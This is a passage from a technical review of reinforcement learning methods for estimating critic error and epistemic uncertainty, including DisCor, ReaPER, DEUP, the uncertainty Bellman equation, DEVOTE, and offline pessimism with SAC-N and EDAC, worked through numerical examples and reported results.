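The match is exact because all the errors have the same sign. If the critic valued A at 0 instead, A's TD error would be 16.2 and its Δ would be 16.2 + 8.1 = 24.3, three times the true error of 8.1. The recursion adds absolute values, so an error in one direction cannot cancel an error in the other.

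Roulette is a harder test because visit counts fail there and ensembles probably do too. Each bet had an estimated value of about $22.65 and led back to the same table, with γ = 0.95. The average TD error of a bet is then about −$1.19, so the values appear to be wrong by little more than a dollar. Solving the recursion Δ = 1.19 + 0.95Δ gives an error estimate of about $24, close to the true error of $22.70.

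That calculation uses the average outcome of a bet, but the practical algorithm learns from one outcome at a time. A bet on a single number usually loses $1 and occasionally wins $35. The average absolute TD error is $2.97, and an agent that kept making such bets would end up with a Δ of about $59. Random rewards therefore inflate the error estimate, and more data does not correct this.

### How DisCor uses the estimate

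DisCor multiplies each transition's contribution to the critic's training by a weight

w(s,a) ∝ exp(−γE[Δ(s′,a′)]/τ)

where τ is a running average of the error estimates. The weight depends on the error in the next state because that is what makes the target wrong. The patent scales its updates by c(s′,a′) for the same reason, but its score comes from visits.

In the chain, τ is about 9. Transitions from C have a weight of 1 because they end the episode, so their targets don't depend on an estimate of the next state's value. Transitions from B have a weight of 0.37 and those from A 0.41. Once the critic has learned that C is worth 10, B's target is correct and B's weight rises to 1, while A's weight falls to 0.24 because B's value is still wrong. Learning therefore works backwards from the end of the episode. Since τ follows the average of Δ, DisCor's weights depend only on the relative sizes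 of the predicted errors, so an error network that exaggerated every error tenfold would produce the same weights.

As written, the formula averages over all possible next states, so every outcome of an action gets the same weight. This avoids the flaw in the patent's update, which gave rare disasters too little weight. An implementation that computes each weight from only the next state stored in the transition brings the flaw back.

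Kumar and colleagues first tested the method on small problems with known true values, where they could also run an "oracle" version that used the real error in place of Δ. The oracle did somewhat better than DisCor, and DisCor generally did better than uniform replay or replay that favours large TD errors. This suggests that using the learned estimate Δ gives much, but not all, of the benefit of knowing the real error.

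DisCor added its weights to soft actor-critic (SAC), which SUNRISE also built on, and tested the result on six difficult robot-arm tasks, including hammering and inserting a peg. It learned faster or reached a higher success rate than plain SAC on most of them. The gain was clearest when one agent had to learn ten tasks together. DisCor's success rate was then 1.5 times SAC's, and after 500,000 steps it had made progress on seven tasks, compared with three for SAC. On standard simulated walking tasks, which SAC already solves, the two performed about equally, though SAC did better on one.

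DisCor also did well when Kumar and colleagues added random noise to the rewards of the walking tasks. The noise was equally strong everywhere, so it was unlikely to make the error network single out the wrong states. Noise in only some states would be a harder test. Most experiments used four runs per method, but the experiments on three Atari games used three runs.

### ReaPER: reliability from the rest of the episode

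The theory behind DisCor gives a weight with two factors. Training should favour transitions with large TD errors, but only if the updated value will be close to the true value. The error after an update is unknown in advance, so Kumar and colleagues replaced the TD-error factor with a constant and kept only the factor that down-weights transitions with inaccurate targets. *Reliability-Adjusted Prioritized Experience Replay* (Pleiss, Sutter and Schiffer, 2025) uses both factors without a second network.

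They build on prioritized experience replay (PER), which picks stored transitions for training in proportion to their absolute TD errors. Their method, ReaPER, multiplies this priority by a reliability score. For step t of an episode with n steps,

reliability(t) = 1 − (|δ| summed over steps t+1 to n) / (|δ| summed over steps 1 to n)

priority(t) = reliability(t) × |δ(t)|

In practice, both factors also carry exponents below 1, which dampen extreme values.

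The reasoning behind the score starts at the last step of an episode, where the target is a reward and contains no estimate, so the reliability is 1. Each earlier target depends on value estimates for later steps, and large TD errors at those steps suggest that the estimates are wrong. Pleiss and colleagues compare this to noughts and crosses, where a beginner who cannot see that a position is lost one move from the end has no chance of seeing it a move earlier.

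If every step has the same TD error, a step's reliability is its position as a fraction of the episode's length. In a ten-step episode, reliability rises from 0.1 at the first step to 1 at the last, whether each TD error is 0.01 or 100. The score ranks steps within an episode but doesn't measure how large the errors are in units of reward.

Pleiss and colleagues prove that ReaPER reduces the critic's error faster than PER, and PER faster than uniform replay, if the bias of a target is at most some constant times the sum of the later absolute TD errors. In a deterministic task where the agent always takes its highest-rated action and that action is the best one, this holds with a constant of 1, because the errors add up as they do in the chain. If the agent undervalues a better action and never takes it, the later TD errors can all be zero while the target is still too low. Pleiss and colleagues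 therefore add a fixed term to the bound for policies that are not optimal, and this term limits how accurate the values can become. Exploration causes a further problem because the target contains the value of the highest-rated next action. If the agent took a different action, the rest of the episode does not reveal an error in that value. This matters because overestimation comes from taking the maximum. DisCor's error network can at least estimate the error for the action not taken, although the estimate may be an extrapolation. The proof also assumes that large TD errors accompany large true errors, which is not the case for A and B in the chain.

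In the version of the chain where the critic values A at 0, the absolute TD errors are 16.2 for A, 0 for B and 10 for C. PER would replay A most often, even though a full update would move A's value from 8.1 too low to 8.1 too high. ReaPER gives A a reliability of 0.62 and a priority of 10.02, against 10 for C, so it replays the two about equally often. This improves on PER, but only C is worth replaying. A's reliability is this high because the denominator includes A's own TD error, so a large TD error raises a transition's own reliability.

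In their experiments, Pleiss and colleagues compared the two replay methods using the same double DQN agent. On three small tasks with 20 runs each, they counted the training steps needed to reach a set score:

| Task | PER | ReaPER | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) | 18,500 | 14,550 | 21% |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 20,650 | 15,850 | 23% |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 54,600 | 38,500 | 29% |

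The runs varied widely. If the runs are treated as independent samples, the difference is about four standard errors for Acrobot but less than two for LunarLander, where the reduction looks largest. ReaPER did reach the target score in more LunarLander runs than PER, 95 per cent against 80 per cent.

On five Atari games chosen to represent the full set of 57, ReaPER's peak score was 30 per cent higher on average. It scored higher on four games and tied on the fifth. Each peak is the best of 200 single-episode evaluations, so luck strongly affects both methods' scores. Pleiss and colleagues also chose the exponents by trying three settings on Qbert, one of the five games.

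ReaPER needs episodes that end because it uses an episode's total TD error to estimate the reliability of each step. While an episode is in progress, ReaPER assumes that its total will match the largest of any stored episode, which keeps the reliability estimates for that episode's steps low. In a task that never ends, ReaPER would always have to use this provisional total.

### DEUP: predicting errors on new data

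DEUP, for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, comes from supervised learning, where labels are real outcomes. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, define epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, the model's expected loss minus the loss that even a perfect model would have. They train one predictor, e(x), of the model's loss and subtract an estimate, a(x), of the irreducible noise:

u(x) = e(x) − a(x)

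With squared loss, the noise term is the variance of the outcome, and u(x) is the squared difference between the model's prediction and the true mean. Unlike an ensemble's spread, u(x) includes errors that every network in the ensemble would share.

The lottery shows why the subtraction is necessary and why it is hard. If a model values a $1 ticket at +$1 instead of −$0.50, its average squared error is 252.00. The variance of the outcome accounts for 249.75 of this, and the remaining 2.25 is the square of the model's $1.50 error. If the variance estimate is 1 per cent too high, the subtraction gives a negative result. Estimating the variance to within 1 per cent takes about ten million tickets, enough to estimate the average payoff to within half a cent. When outcomes are this noisy, the second predictor is harder to learn than the value it is supposed to check.

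Lahlou and colleagues consider three ways to handle the noise. If the process has no noise, a(x) is zero. If the learner can repeat an input, as laboratories do with replicate experiments, the spread of the outcomes gives an estimate of a(x). Otherwise, they set a(x) to zero anyway and treat the predicted loss as an upper limit on the uncertainty. This is reasonable for ranking inputs if the noise is about equal everywhere, but in the lottery it would assign high uncertainty to a value that is known perfectly.

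The error predictor also has to learn from data that the main model has not trained on, because a flexible model's errors on its training data are smaller than its errors on new data. Holding data out would be wasteful when examples are hard to obtain. DEUP instead records the main model's error on every new example just before adding it to the training set.

The main model's error on an input changes during training. The model might be wrong by 5 on a new input and, after training on it, by only 0.1. An error predictor that received only the input would have to output both values for it. Lahlou and colleagues therefore add features that describe what the main model has learned so far: whether the example is already in the training set, how densely the data covers its neighbourhood, and how much the predictions of an ensemble or similar model vary there. The predictor can then learn, for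 instance, that errors are large where data is sparse, which remains useful as the main model improves. When they removed these features, the input alone was not enough for reliable estimates. Including the input alongside the features helped in some tasks and hurt in others.

A DEUP predictor takes two stand-ins for error, familiarity and ensemble spread, as inputs and learns from experience how much error each implies. In an image classification test, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the actual errors on unfamiliar images, compared with 0.38 for an ensemble.

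Lahlou and colleagues trained the predictor on the TD error of a DQN agent, with data density as an additional input, and added its predictions to the Q-values as an exploration bonus. They tested this only on pole balancing, in five runs. The agent's regret, the reward it lost compared with ideal play, was lower than with random exploration or with two methods based on disagreement between networks. They call this a proof of concept. Pole balancing has almost no randomness, so the test did not require a noise estimate. In a task that included a lottery, a bonus based on raw TD errors would keep leading the agent to buy tickets, because the random payouts would keep those errors high.

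Lahlou and colleagues argue that in reinforcement learning almost all data counts as new to the critic, because the targets keep changing. This addresses errors that look too small because the critic has already fitted the data, but it doesn't address wrong targets. In the chain, a predictor trained on TD errors would still learn that A and B are accurate.

### Learning or acting

DisCor changes how much each stored transition counts in training, and ReaPER changes how often the agent replays it. Neither changes how the agent chooses actions, so they affect its behaviour only through the values its critic learns. Kumar and colleagues list this as a limitation, since no weighting can help with transitions the agent never collected. DEUP's reinforcement learning test does change action selection, but it raises the value of uncertain actions, which makes the agent more likely to take them.

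None of the three methods uses predicted error to make an agent cautious. DisCor's Δ would be a natural candidate because it is in the same units as the reward. At the roulette table, subtracting a Δ of $24 from a value of $22.65 gives a negative number, so the agent would leave. Reweighting cannot make it leave, because every bet has the same bad target and DisCor reduces all their weights equally. However, the inflation of Δ by random rewards would matter more in this role, because an agent that subtracts Δ needs its absolute size to be right.

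### Which TD error to learn from

All these methods treat "the TD error" as a single number. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, point out that the term has two meanings, which are equal when the value function is a table but not when it is a neural network. The explicit TD error is the target minus the prediction. The implicit TD error is the change the update makes in the prediction, divided by the step size α.

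For a critic that is a weighted sum of features, the implicit error equals the explicit error times the sum of the squared features. Suppose a state has features 1 and 2, an explicit error of 2 and α = 0.1. The update adds 0.2 and 0.4 to the two weights, so the prediction rises by 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. Dividing this by α gives an implicit error of 10. Training on several transitions at once widens the gap between the two errors further, because each transition also shifts the predictions for the others. Rojas and Lee measured larger gaps with larger networks in the Atari game Breakout, and the gaps shrank as learning stabilized.

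The choice between explicit and implicit TD errors can affect results when an algorithm uses the error to calculate something else. In Breakout, an agent's estimate of its average reward could diverge when it was calculated from explicit errors, but it remained stable with implicit errors. Rojas and Lee did not test reliability scores, but the choice could also affect a score trained on TD errors.

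The explicit version seems the better label for estimating the size of an error. It is in units of reward, and it adds up along an episode to the full error. The implicit version depends on the step size, the features and the rest of the batch. It measures how much an estimate is changing, so it has the same weakness as White and White's intervals.

DisCor's derivation requires a third quantity, the mismatch that remains after the update, which equals the explicit error minus α times the implicit error. In the example, the remaining mismatch is 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 1, whereas a table would leave 1.8. The practical algorithm instead uses the explicit error from before the update, so it overstates the mismatch most where the network learns fastest. This is probably a minor flaw compared with the problem of bad targets. With a table, all three quantities are zero at state A in the chain even though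 A's value is twice what it should be, and only the errors passed back from B and C reveal the problem.

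## Learning the variance of a value estimate: the uncertainty Bellman equation and its relatives

DisCor learns its error estimate in the same way as a value function, with mismatches in place of rewards. Researchers had already replaced rewards with other quantities to learn the variance of the return and the epistemic variance of a value. The equations for these two variances look almost the same, so it is easy to use the wrong one.

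### The variance of the return

Sherstan, Ashley and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Direct and Indirect Temporal-Difference Methods for Estimating the Variance of the Return*, run two TD learners in series. The first learns V(s) as usual. The second learns v(s), a value function whose "reward" is the first learner's squared TD error and whose discount factor is γ²:

v(s) = E[δ² + γ²v(s′)]

Suppose an episode has two steps, with an expected squared TD error of 1 on the first and 4 on the second. Nothing follows the second step, so the variance at the second state is 4. With γ = 0.9, the variance at the first state is 1 + 0.81 × 4 = 4.24. The factor is 0.81 because multiplying a random quantity by 0.9 multiplies its variance by 0.9².

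The equation follows from splitting the gap between a return G and its prediction into the current TD error and the gap that remains at the next state:

G − V(s) = δ + γ(G′ − V(s′))

Squaring the right-hand side gives the sum of δ², γ² times the squared remaining gap, and a cross term. If V is correct, the average return from s′ is V(s′) regardless of what happened on the previous step, so the cross term averages to zero.

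The proof assumes a tabular setting, a fixed policy and a correct value function. It also assumes that the agent reaches a state with a discount factor below 1 within a finite number of steps, which keeps the sums finite. Because a learner never starts with a correct value function, Sherstan and colleagues also bound the error that an incorrect one causes in the variance estimate. If the squared value error and the accumulated cross terms are each at most ε, the variance estimate is off by at most 3ε.

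The earlier three-state chain shows this damage. All its rewards are certain, so the return has no variance, but the critic values C at 20 instead of 10. The direct method then estimates a variance of 100 at C, 81 at B and 65.6 at A, which are the squares of the critic's errors. Early in training, therefore, the learned variance includes both the critic's errors and the randomness of the task, and it reflects only the randomness once the critic is correct.

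The older, indirect method learns the average squared return and subtracts the square of the average return. This is unreliable when returns are large. If the mean is 100 and the variance 4.24, the average squared return is 10,004.24, and underestimating it by just 0.1 per cent makes the estimated variance negative. In a simulated four-step chain, Sherstan and colleagues found that the indirect estimate fell well below zero when the value learner had a larger step size than the second learner, while the direct estimate rose smoothly to the correct value. When they fixed the value estimates at wrong values, the direct variance estimates drifted upwards. The indirect estimates were closer on average but varied so much more that their overall error was larger.

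### The uncertainty Bellman equation

Epistemic uncertainty about Q(s,a) reflects the agent's ignorance of its environment rather than randomness. Many versions of the environment can fit the agent's data, and the agent's policy has a definite Q(s,a) in each one. The epistemic uncertainty is the variance of Q(s,a) across these versions, weighted by how probable each one is given the data.

Suppose a robot is seeking a prize worth 100 behind a door. Given its data, the probability of reaching the door is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.7, and the probability of finding the prize there is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.5. Without discounting, the value of trying is 24, 28, 30 or 35, depending on which combination is true. These four values have a variance of 15.7, or a standard deviation of about 4. The return itself is always 0 or 100, and its standard deviation is about 45.

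Listing every possible environment is out of the question in a larger task. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, avoid this with a recursion, shown here with a discount factor:

u(s,a) = ν(s,a) + γ²E[u(s′,a′)]

The expectation uses the agent's average model of where the action leads, and the policy chooses a′. The local term ν stands for what the agent doesn't know about this one step:

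ν(s,a) = Var(mean reward) + Qmax² × Σ Var(P(s′)) / E(P(s′))

Here P(s′) is the uncertain probability of moving to s′, the sum is over all next states, and Qmax is the largest magnitude any value could have. The first term represents uncertainty about the action's average reward, and the second represents uncertainty about which state the action leads to.

The solution u is never smaller than the true variance of Q, but it can be much larger. Uncertainty about where an action leads matters only if the possible destinations differ in value, but the formula uses Qmax as the bound on each destination's value. The proof also replaces the square of an average with the average of the squares (Jensen's inequality), which ignores that errors about different destinations can partly cancel. For the robot, with Qmax = 100, the equation gives a variance of about 176 instead of 15.7, or a standard deviation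 of 13.2 instead of 4.

The bound also requires that the agent never revisits a state within an episode, so that uncertainty about one step is independent of uncertainty about later steps. Any task of limited length meets this requirement if the state includes the number of steps taken so far.

### Estimating the local term

When values are stored in a table, and under standard assumptions about the agent's prior beliefs, the local term is at most a constant divided by the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. It is therefore a familiarity score, and the recursion passes it back from later states, much as Choshen and colleagues' E-values do. Unlike E-values, u estimates a variance, in squared units of reward.

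For a critic that is a weighted sum of features, O'Donoghue and colleagues replace the inverse visit count by

φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ

where φ lists the features of the current state and Φ stacks the features of all the states in which the agent took the action before. If each state has its own feature, this is exactly one over the visit count. With a neural network, they use the outputs of the last hidden layer as features. Such features tend to ignore irrelevant changes, for example in a game's background, which is convenient. It also creates a blind spot, because a new state whose features resemble those of familiar states will get a low score even if the resemblance is misleading.

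### Why variances add up and standard deviations don't

Many exploration methods add a bonus to the reward at every step, proportional to the standard deviation of the local estimate. O'Donoghue and colleagues illustrate the effect with a choice between two actions. One ends the episode with a single random reward of variance 1. The other leads through ten steps, each with an independent reward of variance 0.1, so the total also has variance 1. After 100 tries of each action, the agent's estimates of both values have a standard error of 0.1.

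Adding variances gives this answer for both actions. Adding standard deviations gives 0.1 for the single step and 0.32 for the ten-step route, and the long route would need 1,000 tries to bring its bonus down to 0.1. In a simulation with 500 runs, the single-step action was better by 1 on average. An agent using the uncertainty Bellman equation learned this quickly, while one using summed bonuses took much longer.

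O'Donoghue and colleagues then added a second output to DQN to learn u alongside Q, and tested the agent on 57 Atari games with three runs each. The agent picks the action with the highest Q + βζ√u, where ζ is drawn separately for each action from a standard normal distribution. This approximates Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one plausible value for each action and acts as if those values were true. The table compares two versions of this agent with ordinary DQN and with a DQN that receives the square root of the local term as a bonus reward.

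| Agent | Median score (human expert = 100) | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79 | 21 |
| DQN with bonus reward | 77 | 24 |
| DQN with learned u, one-step updates | 95 | 26 |
| DQN with learned u, 150-step updates | 126 | 35 |

DQN had a higher mean score than the 150-step version, 689 against 440, only because of the game Atlantis. Over the other 56 games, DQN's mean was 189 and the 150-step version's was 325. The comparison with the bonus agent is confounded because that agent also chose actions by a different rule, epsilon-greedy.

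These results are evidence for an exploration method but provide little evidence about the accuracy of u. O'Donoghue and colleagues call the neural version a heuristic because game states recur, the policy keeps changing, and the network solves the equation only approximately. They also chose the multiplier β = 0.01 by trying several values. Because β is tuned, the agent can do well even if every u is far too large, as long as the values are roughly in the right proportion to one another.

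### An exact equation and its limits

In *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) found a local term that turns the bound into an equality. The term is the variance of the next state's average value under the average model, minus the average, over possible environments, of the variance of the next state's value within each environment. In other words, it is the total uncertainty about the next value minus the part that would remain if the agent knew the environment perfectly.

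The robot's numbers match a small example in their paper. The door is worth 40 or 50, a variance of 25, and the robot reaches it with an average probability of 0.65. An earlier bound by Zhou and colleagues (2020), which uses average next values in place of Qmax, has a local term of 5.0 at the start. It gives 5.0 + 0.65 × 25 = 21.3, which is 36 per cent too high. Uncertainty about the door's value affects the robot only if it gets there, so the variance should be multiplied by the square of the probability, about 0.43, but the recursion multiplies it by 0.65. The exact local term, −0.6, corrects for this and brings the total to 15.7.

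Negative local terms can produce negative variances when the theorem's assumptions fail. Luis and colleagues therefore usually replace these terms with zero, which makes the result a bound again, though tighter than the earlier one.

They tested the method on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row per step and finds the only large reward by going right every time, despite a small penalty per move. With 30 rows, an agent that moves at random has less than one chance in a hundred million of finding it in an episode. Agents using the exact equation found the reward sooner than those using Zhou and colleagues' bound. They also did better on a simulated pendulum with random noise in its angle, at all three noise levels. However, an agent that averaged the values of an ensemble, with no bonus for uncertainty, was a strong competitor on the pendulum and on three simulated walking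 tasks.

Adding networks to an ensemble does not always help either. In the pendulum task, where rewards are rare, most networks learn to predict values near zero. Luis and colleagues suggest that this agreement can make the agent settle on a policy before it has found any reward.

### One number for exploring and for avoiding

The square root of u is in units of reward, as the subtractive rule requires. With λ in place of −κ, that rule becomes

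adjusted value = Q(s,a) + λ√u(s,a)

The choice between three actions depends entirely on λ:

| Action | Q | √u | λ = 1 | λ = 0 | λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 | **8** |
| Less familiar | 10 | 3 | 13 | **10** | 7 |
| New | 8 | 6 | **14** | 8 | 2 |

With a positive λ the agent takes the new action, and with a negative λ it keeps to the familiar one. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) introduces QU-SAC, an algorithm that uses a positive λ to explore and a negative λ to learn from a fixed dataset, where the penalty is often an ensemble's disagreement. Apart from λ and other settings, the only change is that the agent also trains directly on the data when learning from a fixed dataset. The paper reports better performance than with other uncertainty estimates in both cases.

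The sign of λ also determines which errors in u are serious. If u is too high, an optimistic agent wastes some time trying the action, but the resulting data lower u. A pessimistic agent avoids the action, so u stays too high and the agent may never discover that the action was good. If u is too low, an optimistic agent may overlook an action worth trying, while a pessimistic agent relies on a value it should have discounted. An upper bound is therefore safer for an agent that must avoid harm, although the agent will miss some opportunities.

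QU-SAC does not use the exact equation. In tests with neural networks, the theoretical local term was often around 0.001, too small to train on reliably, so Luis and colleagues replaced it with the variance of Q across an ensemble of critics. This counts the same uncertainty repeatedly, because each critic's Q already includes later rewards. If the ensemble's variance is 1 in every state and γ = 0.99, the recursion converges to a variance of about 49, which gives a standard deviation of 7 instead of 1. As with the Atari agent's β, a suitable λ can compensate for an overall factor like this, but √u no longer estimates the error in reward units.

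### When return variance replaces ignorance

If the robot knows both probabilities exactly, 0.65 and 0.45, it also knows that trying for the prize is worth about 29. The direct method of Sherstan and colleagues would still give a standard deviation of about 45.

With λ = 1, an optimistic agent using this number would rate the attempt at about 75 and prefer it to a guaranteed 60. With λ = −1, a pessimistic agent would rate it at −16 and prefer a guaranteed 0, even though the attempt can return more than 0 but never less. Both agents would keep making these mistakes however much experience they gained.

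Variance estimates err in the opposite direction for untried actions, where they are too low. Sherstan and colleagues started most of their estimates at zero, which is harmless if the learner will visit every state. But if an agent subtracts the estimate as a penalty, starting at zero means that actions it has never tried get no penalty.

The confusion is less obvious when a score contains both kinds of variance. Luis and colleagues warn that such a score can send an agent to places with high uncertainty but little to learn. Sherstan and colleagues describe an older method with the same weakness, in which Sakaguchi and Takano (2004) used return variance to set how randomly an agent chooses its actions. When the environment changes, TD errors grow and the agent explores more. But in a noisy, stable environment, the agent would keep acting randomly even after it had nothing left to learn.

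### Deep epistemic value functions

By 2026 the main difficulty was making such estimates work reliably with neural networks. Diaz-Bone and colleagues' method, which they call DEVOTE, has no model of the environment and keeps no visit counts. Its local term is what remains of the fixed random functions g, described earlier, after a network c has learned to cancel them on the agent's data:

d(s,a) = |g(s,a) + c(s,a)|

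This remainder serves as a measure of novelty, and a further network B learns how much of it the agent can reach later:

B(s,a) ← γ[d(s′,a′) + B(s′,a′)]

The method has two policies, one that explores and one that seeks reward. The exploring policy maximises the ordinary value plus d + B, averaged over eight random functions. B bootstraps from the exploring policy's actions. The ordinary critic bootstraps from the reward-seeking policy's actions so that exploratory detours don't distort its estimate of how much reward the agent can earn.

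Diaz-Bone and colleagues note that this has the structure of the uncertainty Bellman equation, but the final version of their method produces a score for reachable novelty rather than an estimate of variance. At first, the network passed back g + c with its sign, so the spread across the random functions reflected uncertainty about the value. The final version passes back the magnitude of g + c, which explored better. Magnitudes add up like standard deviations, not variances. Ten independent remainders of +0.1 or −0.1 have a sum with a standard deviation of 0.32, but their magnitudes add up to 1. This may not matter much for exploration, but if the score were used as a penalty, it would steer the agent away from long unfamiliar routes more than the uncertainty justifies.

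The adjustable length scale of the random functions and the "soft resets" of the exploration networks also proved important. The random functions are sums of cosine waves, and their length scale sets how far from an observed state the novelty returns. Every 250,000 steps, a soft reset mixes the exploration networks' parameters in equal parts with new random ones. Without resets, networks gradually lose their ability to adapt, which exploration requires because the set of novel states keeps changing. In a U-shaped maze, an agent without resets stayed in the part it knew and left the other corridor unexplored.

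Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared DEVOTE with four other methods, all built on SAC and run five times per task:

- plain SAC, which explores only through the randomness of its policy;
- random network distillation, which rewards the agent for states where a network fails to predict the output of a fixed random one;
- Thompson sampling with an ensemble of agents, one of which acts in each episode;
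- SOMBRL, which rewards uncertainty in a learned model of the environment.

In three tasks without reward, the measure was how many different states the agent reached. DEVOTE matched the best competitor on a DeepSea grid with 50 rows and beat all four competitors in a spiral maze and with a simulated running robot, the "cheetah". In the other two tasks, an easy reward led the agent towards a dead end. A four-legged robot earned reward for moving towards its goal, but a wall stood in the way. A robot arm earned reward for lifting a cube, with no hint that it had to carry the cube to a distant target. DEVOTE achieved the highest return in both. Random network distillation was the only other method to solve the wall task, but it explored less than plain SAC in the cube task.

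Diaz-Bone and colleagues obtained these results after tuning the length scale separately for each task, choosing from four candidates according to how well the agent explored in preliminary runs. The best value was 1 in the spiral maze and 7.5 for the cheetah, and the choice strongly affected how much the agent explored in both. Someone with a new task would have to guess the length scale or run the same search, which requires additional interaction with the environment.

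They also tested the random functions on eight standard prediction problems, which involve no reinforcement learning, to see whether the scores were higher for unfamiliar, badly predicted inputs than for familiar ones. Given a random input of each kind, the version with the shortest length scale scored the unfamiliar one higher 84 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for an ordinary ensemble. But its scores were a worse guide to the size of the errors, with an average correlation of only 0.18, against 0.30 for the ensemble.

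## Learning from a fixed dataset: penalties on uncertain values

An agent that can explore has some protection against overestimates, because trying an overvalued action tends to correct its value. An agent in offline reinforcement learning lacks this protection, because it learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions. Researchers use offline learning where experiments are expensive or dangerous, as in healthcare and robotics.

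Suppose every driver in a log of trips slowed down before a certain bend. Slowing down there is worth 10, but the critic extrapolates that accelerating is worth 20, and nothing in the log contradicts this. The agent therefore plans to accelerate, and every state that leads to the bend gets a training target based on that estimate of 20. More training on the same log only spreads the error further.

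An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, tested SAC without any offline correction on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets with scores from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert. Over 18 datasets from three simulated robots, SAC averaged 16.2, while imitating the recorded actions averaged 49.9. On "hopper-medium", which holds data from a one-legged robot with a mediocre policy, SAC scored 0.8 and imitation 54.1. SAC did well on one dataset, scoring 86.8, where the data covered the whole training history of an expert running robot. With data that broad, SAC has to extrapolate values for fewer actions.

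### What pessimism guarantees

A slot machine example shows why it is sensible to choose by the lower end of a confidence interval. Suppose an agent has records for several machines and, for each one, an interval that contains its true average payout. The agent picks the machine with the highest lower end. That machine's average payout is at least its lower end, which is at least as high as the best machine's lower end. Compared with picking the best machine, the agent therefore loses at most the width of the best machine's interval on average, however poor the data are for the others. An agent that picks the highest estimate can lose more than this if the data for the machine it picks are poor.

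*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) uses slot machines to introduce a more general result. With pessimism, the data need to cover only the policy the agent is meant to match, instead of every candidate policy. The drawback, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, is that the agent avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high.

Even offline, pessimism can do worse than other ways of choosing. If a mediocre slot machine has a thousand recorded plays and an excellent one has two, a pessimistic method will probably pick the mediocre one. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews a proof that greedy, optimistic and pessimistic methods are all optimal in the worst case for problems of this kind, and that each can beat the others on particular datasets. Pessimism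 does well when good actions appear often in the data.

### SAC-N: the lowest of N critics

An and colleagues' first method, SAC-N, trains N critics from different random starting points and uses the lowest of their values, both in the training target and when improving the policy. Leaving out SAC's usual bonus for random behaviour, the target is

y = r + γ min Qⱼ(s′,a′)

where the minimum is over the N critics. The minimum of several noisy estimates is too low by as much as their maximum is too high. If the critics' values for an action follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, then

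E[min Qⱼ] = m − c(N)σ

with c = 0.56 for 2 critics, 1.54 for 10, 2.25 for 50 and 3.04 for 500. This is the subtractive rule again, and the number of critics sets κ.

Suppose the critics value a familiar action at 8 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one at 12 with a standard deviation of 3:

| Critics | Familiar action | Unfamiliar action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.7 | 10.3 | unfamiliar |
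| 10 | 7.2 | 7.4 | unfamiliar |
| 50 | 6.9 | 5.3 | familiar |
| 500 | 6.5 | 2.9 | familiar |

In An and colleagues' measurements with ten critics, taking the minimum lowered the values of random actions much more than those of recorded actions throughout training. SAC-N averaged 84.5 over the 18 datasets, compared with 73.7 in their own runs of conservative Q-learning (CQL), the leading method at the time. CQL lowers the values of actions the policy favours, relative to those of recorded actions, whether or not the critic's estimates for them are reliable. SAC-N lets the agent choose actions outside the data where its critics' estimates agree, and on the medium datasets it chose actions further from the recorded ones than CQL did. On hopper-medium it scored 100.3, about as well as an expert, although the policy that generated the data was only roughly a third as good.

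It needed 500 critics to do so, compared with 10 for the running robot. Raising the penalty by adding critics takes a lot of computation, since going from 10 to 500 only doubles c.

### EDAC: making the critics disagree

An and colleagues traced the need for so many critics to the way the critics' values change near recorded actions. Suppose an action is a single number, such as the force on a joint, and two critics both assign the recorded action, 0, a value of 10. If their slopes there are 4 and 4.2, they assign action 1 values of 14 and 14.2. The minimum is 14, so the policy moves away from the data, although the data contain no evidence for either slope. If the slopes are 4 and −4, the values are 14 and 6 at action 1, and 6 and 14 at action −1. The minimum is 6 on both sides, so the policy stays at 0.

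Robots have several joints, so critics' slopes can differ in most directions and still agree in one, which the policy will then exploit. EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic) adds a term to the training loss, weighted by η, that penalises similar slopes in each pair of critics at the recorded actions. EDAC averaged 85.2 with 50 critics for the hopper and 10 for the other two robots.

An alternative to EDAC that forced apart the critics' values instead of their slopes failed. On expert data from a walking robot, its return was at most 511, compared with 5,236 for EDAC. It made the critics disagree about recorded actions too, and a penalty can only steer the agent back to the data if the critics disagree more about actions outside it.

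The spread among EDAC's critics depends partly on η, so it no longer measures only the uncertainty due to limited data. The right η also depends on the dataset. With 50 critics on hopper-medium, EDAC scored 7.3 at η = 0 and 101.6 at η = 1. On data from a random hopper policy, the same change lowered its score from 25.3 to 6.7.

Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) reran both algorithms in *CORL*, a library of offline methods. EDAC averaged 92.9 on nine datasets from the same three robots, the highest of ten methods. It again scored above 100 on hopper-medium, where SAC-N scored 40.8, down from its original 100.3. Both methods scored zero on all six datasets in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot navigates a maze. With a simulated robotic hand they averaged 12.4 and 18.8, while plain imitation averaged 48.2. The good results on the walking robots did not carry over to the maze or the hand,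 and Tarasov and colleagues do not establish whether too much caution was the cause.

### Values for every level of confidence

SAC-N and EDAC fix the degree of pessimism before the agent acts. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train one critic that covers many degrees of pessimism and choose among them while the agent acts. Their critic takes δ as an extra input, and Q(s,a,δ) is the largest lower bound on the best policy's true value that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. A smaller δ therefore gives a more cautious value.

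When values are stored in a table, each step of the recursion subtracts a penalty

α√(log(1/δ)/n(s,a))

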